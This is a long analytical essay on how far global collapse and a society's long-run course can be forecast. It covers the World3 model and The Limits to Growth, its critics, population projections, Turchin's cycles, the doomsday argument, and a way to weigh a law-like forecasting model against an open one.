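In Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island, people harvest a single stock that regrows slowly. A quarter of a century earlier, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a much larger model of the same kind for the whole world. According to MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, the engineer Jay Forrester sketched the first version in 1970 on a flight home from a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about economic growth. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues developed it into a model called World3. They described the results in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold more than 10 million copies.

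### How World3 works

World3 divides the world into five sectors: population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, such as people, factories or ore in the ground. Flows such as births, investment and mining change the stocks, and about a hundred causal links connect them.

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more babies, and more factories make more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Hunger, pollution and the exhaustion of mines slow this growth, but only after a delay. A baby takes about 15 years to grow old enough to have children, and some pollutants take 20 years to make people ill. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples stop having more than two children each. Population and industry can therefore pass the level that the planet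 can support before anything slows them down.

The team's best-known simulation, the standard run, assumes no great change in people's values or in how the economy works. In 1970, 95% of the resources of 1900 are still in the ground. But use keeps growing, the mines run down, and mining takes more and more capital. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, of which 7 wear out each year. Capital outside mining produces goods worth a third of its own value each year, and a quarter of those goods become new capital. The economy then grows only if mining takes less than 16% of the capital. If mining takes 5%, the economy adds 7.9 units a year, and if mining takes 30%, it adds 5.8, fewer than wear out.

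In the standard run, industry shrinks once investment can no longer replace worn-out capital. Farming depends on fertiliser and machinery, so food production falls too. The population keeps rising for a while, and then hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

The team assumed enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by a fraction g each year, the supply lasts only

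ln(1 + 250 × g) ÷ g

years. At 4% growth that is 60 years. Doubling the supply adds only another 16, and in the run with doubled resources, pollution ends growth instead. Better technology postponed the collapse in other runs but never beyond 2100. The world avoided collapse only when people deliberately limited both population and industry.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) said that the exact timing of events in its model was "not meaningful", but that without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century".

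### Checking the model against data

Turner (2008) compared three of the scenarios with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. Turner (2014), *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, reached the same conclusion and pointed out that, in the standard run, industrial output per person begins a sharp decline at about 2015 and the population starts to fall after about 2030. The economist John Quiggin thought this "a pretty big call" when 2015 was less than four months away, and he reposted the comment a year later in *Is global collapse imminent?* (Quiggin 2015). The sharp decline in industrial output per person did not happen.

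*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compared four scenarios from a 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, such as births, food and industrial output. Branderhorst wrote it as a Harvard thesis and published it as an article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. The last column of this table shows how many variables each scenario matched best, counting ties.

| Scenario | Assumptions | What happens | Best matches |
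|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Resources run short, then collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution causes collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very rapid innovation | Technology becomes costly, moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same innovation, with smaller families and limits on industry | No decline in welfare | 3 |

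The two scenarios that fitted best end very differently but hardly diverge before 2020, so a match with the past cannot confirm a collapse. If someone gives collapse a 30% chance, and the data so far fit a collapse and a soft landing equally well, the chance remains 30%. Evidence can favour one over the other only where they differ, at the peak and afterwards.

Two of the variables that should give early warning of collapse showed no sign of it. The death rate was rising in all four scenarios but not in the real world, and people had more food than in any of the scenarios.

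*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted 35 of the model's settings to fit the last 50 years of data more closely. The average error fell by 18%, and the refitted model showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030 caused by a resource shortage. But the fit worsened for food, human welfare and resources themselves. Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose to 102%.

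Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that industrial data did not yet show a turning point. They also acknowledge that the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies in a collapse. They saw possible warning signs in the UN's Human Development Index, which fell after 2019, and in the death rate, which rose in 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic explains both changes, and the index has since passed its 2019 level.

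The variables that cause collapse in World3 are also the hardest to measure. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note that the model's figures for non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution are hard to check. Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption and carbon dioxide in the air as proxies. Good matches for population and output are therefore weak evidence of how close the limits are.

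### What did the critics object to?

The most detailed early criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) reports that one of its members, Marie Jahoda, thought the model needed "an extra variable – man". World3 had no prices, and people could not switch from a scarce material to a plentiful one. The Sussex researchers and the economist William Nordhaus both found that small changes to the rate of technical progress changed how the World models behaved, and could even remove the collapse.

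The MIT team replied that they had built technology into each relationship in the model and had left out only technologies that were not yet feasible, because they did not want to stake society's future on inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. That rule is reasonable for planning, but it biases a forecast. A forecaster who applied it in 1972 would have left out cheap solar power, which now supplies much of the growth in the world's electricity.

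Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, shows how much depends on technical progress. In a simple economy with fixed land and shrinking resources, income per person rises only if

h > (1 − ω − δ) × n + λ × μ

Here h is the yearly rate of technical progress and n is population growth. The shares of output that go to labour, capital and resources are ω, δ and λ, and μ is the fraction of the remaining resources that people use each year. With shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, population growth of 1% and resource use of 0.5%, the threshold rate of technical progress is 0.25% a year. Over a century, income per person falls by 27% with no progress and grows about 2.5-fold with progress of 1% a year. Technical progress in rich countries has historically been 1 to 2% a year.

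This result assumes that capital and labour can always replace scarce resources. Nordhaus accepts that the economy would decline if each unit of output needed a minimum amount of some scarce resource and the right kind of technical progress did not occur. Rising prices would signal the shortage but could not end it. So the dispute is about facts, above all whether any such resource exists and whether people can find a substitute before it runs short.

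Other critics showed that small changes to World3's settings could greatly alter its curves. Branderhorst replies that Turner repeated those tests and still found overshoot and collapse each time. Nordhaus answers that the tests changed the size of the limits but not their nature. If a fixed stock faces endless growth, doubling the stock only delays the end. A preprint, *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), likewise argues that the design of the scenarios makes every growth-based path end in collapse, in capitalist and socialist societies alike. Collapse is a robust result within World3, but that is not evidence that the real world has the same structure.

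The baseline in the MIT team's 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, gave more definite dates. According to Nordhaus, it had food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the next three decades, and industrial output per person peaking around 2010. The world's food supply per person rose instead. The team had always said that World3 could not give dates, but if wrong dates are excused for that reason, a close match with the data is only weak evidence for the model.

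### A bet on five metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity, bet the economist Julian Simon that metals would become more expensive. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price after inflation was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the total price after inflation fell from $1,000 to about $424, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

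Simon argued that scarcity encourages people to find new deposits, use less and switch materials, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper cables with glass fibre. The bet is weak evidence for this, because the result depended on the decade. Copper averaged about $1,800 a tonne in 2000 and $7,500 in 2010, when China was building quickly, so its price more than tripled even after adjusting for inflation. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists tested the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten.

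A steady trend of 1% a year changes a price by about 10% in a decade, while booms, slumps and new mines can halve or triple it. So one ten-year bet could not show whether metals were slowly becoming scarcer. Branderhorst adds that nobody from the MIT team took part in the bet, and that World3 does not model individual metals.

### Would farming alone have led here?

The World3 model starts in 1900, when industry was already growing fast. The physicist Tom Murphy, writing on Do the Math, argues that the path to collapse began with farming and that fossil fuels only hastened it. He fits a steady growth rate to each era of population history and works out when the world would have reached 8 billion people if that rate had continued.

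| Era | Growth per year | Time for the population to double | Year it reaches 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 0.042% | 1,650 years | 8800 |
| City-states | 0.12% | 578 years | 3800 |
| Enlightenment | 0.41% | 169 years | 2300 |
| Fossil fuels | 0.82% | 85 years | 2090 |
| Green Revolution | 1.7% | 41 years | 2020 |

Murphy concludes that farming put people on course to dominate the planet within a few thousand years, a short time compared with the roughly 200,000 years they spent as foragers. Murphy also concludes that the harm to other species would eventually have reached a breaking point even without coal and oil.

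The arithmetic is correct, but the date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. On the farming path there would be about 465 million people today. If that population grew by 0.03% a year instead of 0.042%, it would reach 8 billion around the year 11,500, and at 0.06%, around 6800. Estimates of ancient populations are too uncertain to determine which rate is right.

The path also assumes that farmers could keep increasing what the land supports. In Kremer's model, supporting 17 times as many people at the same income requires technology about 2.6 times as productive, which is not impossible over 7,000 years. Fuel is a harder limit. If each of 8 billion people burned 3.1 kg of firewood a day, Ishida's figure for preindustrial societies, they would need 9 billion tonnes a year, about four times as much wood as the world now cuts for all purposes. Murphy accepts that the population might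 never have reached today's size this way, but argues that people would have found other sources of energy, since hundreds of millions would have been experimenting for thousands of years. That is plausible for wind and water power. But people in many places burned coal for centuries without coming to depend on it, so trying a fuel did not always lead to relying on it.

The weakest step is from growth to breakdown. Environmental damage can be written as

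damage = people × output per person × damage per unit of output

Murphy's path fixes only the first of these. A population growing by 0.042% a year does no extra damage if its methods become 0.042% cleaner each year. *The Limits to Growth* also gives a reason to think slow growth would have been safer, since the delays it describes cause overshoot only when a system changes quickly. A population that doubles in 1,650 years has far more time to respond than one that doubles in 41. But slow damage is easy to miss, and farmers in southern Iraq kept making their soil saltier for three thousand years.

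Murphy thinks that few societies have put ecological limits first, and that those that did were overpowered by their neighbours. Such competition makes restraint harder, but it doesn't make breakdown inevitable, because rivals have sometimes agreed on common limits.

### Overshoot as human nature

The ecologist William Rees makes a similar argument from biology in *The Human Ecology of Overshoot* (2023). He argues that people, like other species, multiply exponentially, consume whatever is available and spread into every habitat they can use unless something checks them. Hunger and disease used to do so, but science and fossil fuels weakened those checks, and in two centuries the population grew eightfold and the world economy more than a hundredfold. Rees concludes that a large fall in population this century is inevitable, though in setting out the paper's aim he says only that present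 trends "may well" cause one if nobody addresses them.

His evidence of ecological damage is strong. Wild mammals now make up only 4% of the weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Monitored vertebrate populations have shrunk by about 70% on average in half a century.

The claim about human nature fits the fall in birth rates less well, because in most of the richest countries, where food is plentiful, couples no longer have enough children to replace themselves. Other species do not respond to abundance in this way. World3 accounts for this change better than Rees's theory does, because birth rates in the model fall as industry grows.

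Rees can reply that fewer births do not mean less consumption. About four billion people live in poorer countries and still need more food, housing and energy. But the ecological footprint, the measure of overshoot that Rees helped to devise, depends heavily on fossil fuel use. It compares the land and sea needed to meet people's demands with the area available, and by this measure humanity uses about 1.8 Earths. Roughly 60% of that is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide. Without emissions from fossil fuels, the footprint would be about 0.7 Earths. The index misses some damage, such as soil erosion, but whether the overshoot it measures continues depends more on energy than on the number of people.

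### Breaking the link between growth and damage

The protection of the ozone layer is the clearest case of governments removing a global threat. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chlorine compounds used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. In a 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected the layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

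The Montreal Protocol had unusual advantages, because only a few companies made the chemicals it restricted and they soon had substitutes. Luck also helped. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds from bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. The world might then have had a severe ozone hole everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for. The episode is evidence that ecological breakdown is not inevitable, but also that people may not always notice the danger in time.

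Carbon dioxide is much harder to replace because nearly every industry produces it. Economists use the term decoupling for output growing faster than the damage it causes. Decoupling is relative if the damage still rises and absolute if it falls. If the economy grows by 3% a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 2%, total emissions still rise by about 1%. At the same growth rate, cutting total emissions by 5% a year would require emissions per unit to fall by about 8%.

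Rees calls decoupling a "bizarrely nonsensical myth". MacNeil quotes Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, who found no evidence that the whole world could achieve absolute decoupling of economic growth from resource use. The record so far supports their finding for materials such as sand, metal and timber.

Some countries, however, have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew. Britain's emissions have halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%. Some of that fall came from importing goods made elsewhere, but emissions also fell with imports counted. According to the Global Carbon Project's 2025 report, fossil emissions fell over the previous decade in 35 countries whose economies grew. Together they produced just over a quarter of the world's emissions, so absolute decoupling is possible but not yet the global pattern. If global emissions peaked in 2025, as the IEA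 thinks they may have, the world as a whole is only now reaching absolute decoupling.

A peak in emissions would not stop the warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. In Nordhaus's model, if a pollutant accumulates and has a catastrophic threshold, output can grow indefinitely only if emissions per unit of output keep falling. He calculated in 1992 that, if a doubling of carbon dioxide were the threshold, the world could emit at most 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year in the long run. It now emits about 10 billion from fossil fuels alone. Nordhaus did not claim that a doubling would be catastrophic, but on those figures the world has to cut its emissions, not just slow their growth.

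### Damage to the planet and the collapse of societies

The planetary boundaries framework is the main modern successor to the idea of global limits. The Substack writer eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, points out that its designers say they build on the earlier work. They named nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the state it has had since farming began, and estimated a safe limit for each. Scientists led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in September 2025 that people had crossed seven of the nine:

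- climate change
- loss of living nature
- clearing of land
- disruption of fresh water
- excess nitrogen and phosphorus
- synthetic chemicals and plastics
- ocean acidification, the newest to be crossed

Only the ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air were still within their limits.

Crossing a planetary boundary means a higher risk of large and perhaps irreversible change, not that ecosystems or societies fail at that point. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s and is now above 420. Since the late 1980s, the world's population has grown by about three billion and average incomes have risen, even as environmental damage has accumulated.

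Warming is likely to continue for decades. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their latest promises. Either would be very damaging. The UN's climate panel expects more than 99% of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 2°C, and hot, poor countries would suffer the worst losses of harvests and working hours.

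Estimates of the income lost to about 3°C of warming run from a few per cent to more than a fifth. If income per person would otherwise have tripled by 2100, a loss of a fifth would be heavy but would still leave people 2.4 times as rich as today, so it would not amount to a collapse. These estimates deserve only limited trust. They mostly extend the effects of past weather to temperatures that no farming society has known, and they leave out wars, mass migration and sudden changes such as the failure of a major ocean current. The MIT team also left wars and epidemics out of World3, so neither kind of model can rule out a collapse that begins with a political crisis.

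Researchers who continued the MIT team's work have moved away from forecasting sudden collapse. Jørgen Randers, one of the original team, forecast in 2012 that the world economy would stagnate around the middle of this century and then decline without crashing. Nebel and colleagues describe a newer model, Earth4All, which divides the world into regions and includes inequality. In its pessimistic scenario, "Too little too late", climate damage and social tension grow and well-being slowly declines. In its optimistic scenario, "Giant leap", new policies reverse these trends.

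## How far ahead can a society's course be predicted?

Modellers of ecological collapse have to guess how people will respond to shortage. Population forecasters have an easier task, because most of the people who will be alive in thirty years are alive now. They have also published forecasts since the 1950s, so others can check their record.

### Counting people who are already alive

Demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of people of each age and sex, and apply death rates to find how many will live another year. They multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age to find the number of births, and then add or subtract migrants. They repeat this each year from the new totals. According to *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014), almost all population projections work this way, including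 the UN's.

Suppose a country has 300 girls and women under 25, 200 aged 25–49 and 100 aged 50–74, and that everyone dies at 75. If each woman has one daughter, the female population grows from 600 to 900 in fifty years, even though each generation only replaces itself. This happens because the large young group grows up and replaces the smaller older groups, an effect called population momentum. The table compares this case with one in which women have 0.75 daughters on average, or about 1.5 children.

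| Years ahead | One daughter each | 0.75 daughters each | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 800 | 725 | 9% |
| 50 | 900 | 694 | 23% |
| 100 | 900 | 390 | 57% |
| 200 | 900 | 123 | 86% |

An error in forecasting births at first affects only the projected number of children, but it compounds when that generation has children of its own. Population projections therefore work for decades but not for centuries.

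### The UN's record

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) puts the error at 3.6%, measured against the UN's later estimate of 6.06 billion. Von Foerster's doomsday equation, published in 1960, gave 6.9 billion for 2000. Later UN forecasts for that year were off by 1% to 7%. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most projections for 1970–2020 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates.

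Population forecasts are less accurate for single countries than for the world, because errors for different countries partly cancel out in the world total. For single countries, the average error was under 5% five years ahead and 17% thirty years ahead. Twenty years ahead, it was 4% for countries of 100 million people or more and 19% for those with fewer than a million. The starting figures can also be wrong. Nigeria's 1991 census led forecasters to cut their estimates of its population by almost 30%.

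The errors were largest for the age groups about which the method has the least information. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN overestimated the number of children under five by 12% and underestimated the number of people over 80 by 12%. For ages between about 15 and 64, the errors for major regions were no more than 2%. Every UN forecast for 2000 that the council checked was too high, mainly because birth rates had fallen faster than expected in several countries.

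### When will the population peak?

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition in October 2026, gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle forecast a population of 8.8 billion in 2100, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*. IHME's *Fertility forecasts and their implications for population growth* (2024) projects that birth rates will be too low to sustain the population in 97% of countries by 2100.

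The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, in which IIASA is a partner, produces the population scenarios that climate researchers use. Two economists, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), give the lowest forecast of the population peak in *Terra Incognita* and argue that the world is probably already below replacement fertility. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports their dates.

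| Forecaster | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre, central scenario | a little over 10 billion, about 2080 | about 10 billion |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion, about 2056 | below 9 billion |

The forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about countries where birth rates are already low. The UN has tended to assume that these rates will level off or recover a little. Resilience's *Stubborn Expectations* (2024) compares the paths the UN assumed in six editions between 2010 and 2022, while actual rates kept falling. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion, and in 2024 one of 10.3 billion. If a forecast uses all the available evidence,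 later revisions should raise it about as often as they lower it, so this run of cuts suggests that the UN assumed birth rates that were too high. The cuts don't prove this, since South Korea's recent rise shows that very low rates can recover somewhat.

### After 2100

Once the age structure has stabilized, each generation is roughly F ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before, where F is the total fertility rate. If the world has 10 billion people in 2100 and a generation lasts 30 years, this rule gives 8.5 billion people in 2200 at a fertility rate of 2.0, 5.4 billion at 1.75 and 3.3 billion at 1.5. A difference of a quarter of a child per woman therefore changes the total by two or three billion, and that difference is far too small for any theory of birth rates to predict.

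IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes full projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. The highest scenario has 1.6 times as many people as the lowest in 2100 and 16 times as many in 2300, when the scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. The central scenario, with a long-run fertility rate of 1.75, has 4.2 billion. KC's *Humanity after the peak* (2026) notes in its abstract that even the lowest path is not an extinction scenario.

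Over such periods the forecaster has to predict how societies would react to their own decline. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* summarizes a study in which the world's fertility rate could not fall below 1.2 births per woman or stay at that level for long. At 1.2 the population would shrink by 98% in two centuries. The study's assumption that people would act before then is reasonable, but it is a guess about politics. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick reply that nothing in an economy pushes the rate back up to 2.1.

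*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) examines what would happen if birth rates recovered. The size at which the world's population settled would depend permanently on when the recovery began, a form of path dependence. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is 29% smaller than the last, so delaying the recovery by one generation would make every later generation 29% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

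### Laws of history

Demographers extrapolate rates without claiming to know what drives history. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can do more than that over the long run, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. His argument rules out detailed forecasts of future science, but not predictions of patterns that recur regardless of what people discover.

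Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, thinks that political violence is such a pattern. He builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions, and multiplies three pressures to get an index of political stress:

stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of state finances

Because the pressures multiply, a 50% rise in each of the three raises the index 3.4-fold. In a letter to *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnant wages, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. He also noted that American unrest had spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another spike could be due around 2020.

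The murder of George Floyd in 2020 set off some of the largest protests in American history, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev had checked the forecast in *PLOS ONE* in August 2020 and found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

This is better evidence than most theories of history can offer, because Turchin published the forecast beforehand and gave a date. But three spikes give only two intervals of fifty years, and the spike that the cycle should have produced around 1820 did not happen. Turchin also did not say in the letter how much unrest would count as success. How far the result should raise confidence in the theory depends on how likely the unrest was if the theory were wrong. Suppose someone gave the theory a 20% chance of being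 right, and the unrest an 80% chance of happening if it was. If the unrest had only a 20% chance of happening under a wrong theory, their confidence should rise to 50%. If it had a 50% chance, because protests were increasing in much of the world, their confidence should rise only to 29%.

To test such theories on more cases, Turchin and colleagues founded Seshat, a database of past societies, in 2011. In a 2018 paper, they scored 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years on nine measures, such as population, levels of government and writing, and found that a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation. Societies that grew large therefore tended to become complex in similar ways. This supports determinism about the form societies take as they grow, but it does not show that any particular society was bound to grow.

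Researchers using the database have also made mistakes. In 2019 a team including Turchin reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared after societies became complex. Critics showed that the result depended on the team's choice to treat missing evidence of such belief as evidence that it was absent. The team retracted the paper in 2021, though its members reached the same conclusion when they reanalysed the data. Small early societies left few written records, so the gaps are largest for the societies that matter most to the argument. Some historians also dispute how the researchers turned uncertain sources into yes-or-no entries.

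### Learning from a single history

Even a perfect database would describe only one run of world history, and knowing how it turned out distorts our judgement of how likely it was. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at well over half. Historians who explain why Britain industrialised first face the same temptation to overestimate how likely that was.

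Survival also distorts the record, because an extinction leaves no one to write about it. If 1,000 worlds each had a 10% chance per century of losing all their people, about 350 would still be inhabited after ten centuries, and historians in every one of them could truthfully write that extinction had never happened. Our own survival is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. The problem is much smaller for local collapses, because people elsewhere, or later, can study the Maya cities or the empty houses on Henderson Island.

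Historians have only one history to observe, but they can partly make up for this by reasoning carefully about how events could have gone differently. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for such counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The examples come from earlier sections.

| Test | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows | "No coal" could mean costly imported wood or far less heat |
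| Consistent steps | Each step must be compatible with the change | A Britain without coal might not have had the ships and iron to import so much wood |
| Minimal rewriting | Change as little known history as possible | A power grid twenty years earlier needs power stations before a practical dynamo |
| Fit with theory | Use well-supported theories to link cause and effect | Demand for pumps depends on how deep the mines are |
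| Fit with statistics | Respect well-supported general patterns | A more religious France would probably still have had fewer births eventually |
| Further predictions | The same reasoning should predict other evidence | Allen's theory of wages predicts more threshing machines where labour is short |

The last test is the most useful because it lets evidence count against a counterfactual. The rule of minimal rewriting makes accidents easier to test than deep causes, since a historian can remove a court case from 1877 with a small change to history, but not the growth of cities. Historians who rely on the rule may therefore overrate contingency.

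### Six hard steps to the end

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) attempts a very long forecast from a single history and concludes that the Industrial Revolution began the last phase of human existence. His argument borrows the "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period.

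Suppose that life on a planet must complete k steps in a row, and that each would usually take far longer than the time available. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to tᵏ. On most planets life never completes them, and where it does, it usually finishes late. Among the planets where it finishes, the chance that it does so in the last fifth of the available time is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 20% for one step and 74% for six.

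Naudé lists six steps to industrialization: a large population, knowledge, smaller families, suitable institutions, a culture of growth and cheap energy. The Industrial Revolution began roughly 300,000 years into human history, so Naudé infers that most of that history is over.

The weak point in Naudé's argument is the length of the available time. Carter had independent evidence of when the Earth's habitable period would end, because the Sun is slowly getting hotter. Nobody has such evidence for the end of humanity, which is what Naudé wants to predict. His conclusion also depends almost entirely on there being six hard steps. If people last a million years, the Industrial Revolution came 30% of the way through. The chance of completing six steps that early is 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand, but with only one step it is 30%.

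The evidence for six steps is poor. A larger population produces more knowledge, as in Kremer's model, so the steps are not independent chance events. Naudé dates the completion of the last step to about 1700, but English families did not start to shrink until 1877. Naudé also fitted a power of time to historians' estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1700 and got an exponent of 0.6, which would mean roughly one step.

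Naudé keeps the assumption and calculates what world output would have had to be for the exponent to be 6. The calculation leaves the estimates for the years 1 and 1700 unchanged and replaces those in between with a curve that rises with the sixth power of time. This lowers the estimate for 1600 from $778 billion to $681 billion. The new figures cannot support the assumption, because Naudé chose them to match it. Even with good data, the growth of output would not indicate the number of steps, because output is not a probability.

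Naudé then estimates how long humanity has left in several ways. One is the doomsday argument, which assumes that we are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of all human births. About 117 billion people have been born, so there is a 50% chance that no more than another 117 billion will be. At 134 million births a year, those births would take about 870 years. But if the population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there, Naudé estimates that they would take about 3,500 years. Falling birth rates, which Naudé elsewhere treats as a sign of decline, therefore lengthen this estimate.

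Another estimate applies the same idea to time. If we live at a random moment in the industrial era, there is a 95% chance that the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. If the era began in 1700, 326 years ago, the range is 8 to 12,700 years. The result depends on the starting point, and the method provides no way to choose one. Counting from the beginning of farming, 11,600 years ago, gives roughly 300 to 450,000 years, and counting from the origin of our species gives an upper limit of 7.8 million. Naudé also notes the physicist Ken Olum's objection that a person is more likely to exist at all if the species lasts long and has many members, which weakens the argument for an early end.

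The physical limit on energy use is much firmer. All the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 18 terawatts, and Naudé repeats Tom Murphy's calculation that if this grew by 2.3% a year, the oceans would boil in about 414 years. At 1.8%, which Naudé gives as the economy's average growth rate, it would take about 530 years. If an artificial superintelligence raised growth to 35% a year, it would take 26 years by Naudé's estimate. The arithmetic is nearly right, and it shows that energy use cannot keep growing at such rates. Murphy concludes that growth will end, which can happen without a collapse.

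### What would happen sooner or later?

Philosophers who study the very long run have proposed looser regularities than Naudé's. Nick Bostrom put forward the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

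The conjecture covers only whether a capability arrives, not when or where, and it depends on effort continuing. That condition matters more the likelier effort is to end. In the first section's example of a change with a 20% chance per century, a 10% risk of losing the opportunity each century cut the overall chance to 71%, while a 1% risk would cut it only to 96%. Even if every capability eventually arrives, the order remains open. Bostrom argues elsewhere for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, which makes sense only if people can influence the order. The conjecture is hard to test because a missing capability could still arrive later, and because people can disagree about which capabilities are "important" and "basic".

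In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill assesses an action's long-run effect by how significant the resulting state of affairs is, how long it lasts (persistence), and whether and when it would have come about anyway (contingency). If a campaign wins a reform that lasts 1,000 years, but others would have won it 50 years later, the campaign accounts for only 5% of the reform's duration.

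MacAskill thinks that moral values can be far more contingent than technologies. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he argues might not have happened without the campaign that began among a small number of Quakers. No society arrived at abolition independently, as eleven regions did with farming, but abolition spread through one connected world, so it is again a single case. The fall in birth rates is a reason not to read too much into that case, because attitudes to family size changed almost everywhere after they changed in France.

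MacAskill also compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. On this view, early on an accident can determine which values win, but once those values have won, a forecaster who knows them can predict a great deal about the society.

### Forecasting with two views at once

A forecaster who cannot decide between a law-like view and an open one does not have to choose. Suppose that both views estimate the chance of the same event over the same period, such as a fall of a quarter in the world's population by 2100. The combined forecast is

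P = w × L + (1 − w) × O

where L is the chance under the law-like model, O is the chance under the open one, and w is the weight the forecaster gives to the law-like model. If L is 60%, O is 10% and w is 30%, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. All these figures are illustrative, including the ranges in this table, which changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Forecast | Effect of a 10-point rise |
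|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the law-like model (30%) | 10–70% | 15–45% | 5 points |
| Chance under the law-like model (60%) | 40–80% | 19–31% | 3 points |
| Chance under the open model (10%) | 5–20% | 22–32% | 7 points |

A one-point change in the open model's estimate shifts the forecast more than a one-point change in any other input, because that model has most of the weight. But the choice of weight affects the forecast most overall, because reasonable people disagree far more about the weight than about the estimates. A forecaster will therefore usually learn more by testing which view is right than by refining either model.

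Evidence can change the weight given to each model. Suppose the law-like model gave a 50% chance of a visible decline in industry by now, as World3's standard run would suggest, and the open model gave 5%. If no decline has appeared, the weight on the law-like model falls from 30% to 18%. If each model's estimate of the chance of collapse stays the same, the combined forecast falls from 25% to 19%.

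The same reasoning applies to a longer forecast. If the two models' chances of 60% and 10% held for every century, getting through the first would be evidence against the law-like model and would lower its weight to 16%. The forecast for the second century would then be 18%, although the danger under each model had not changed.
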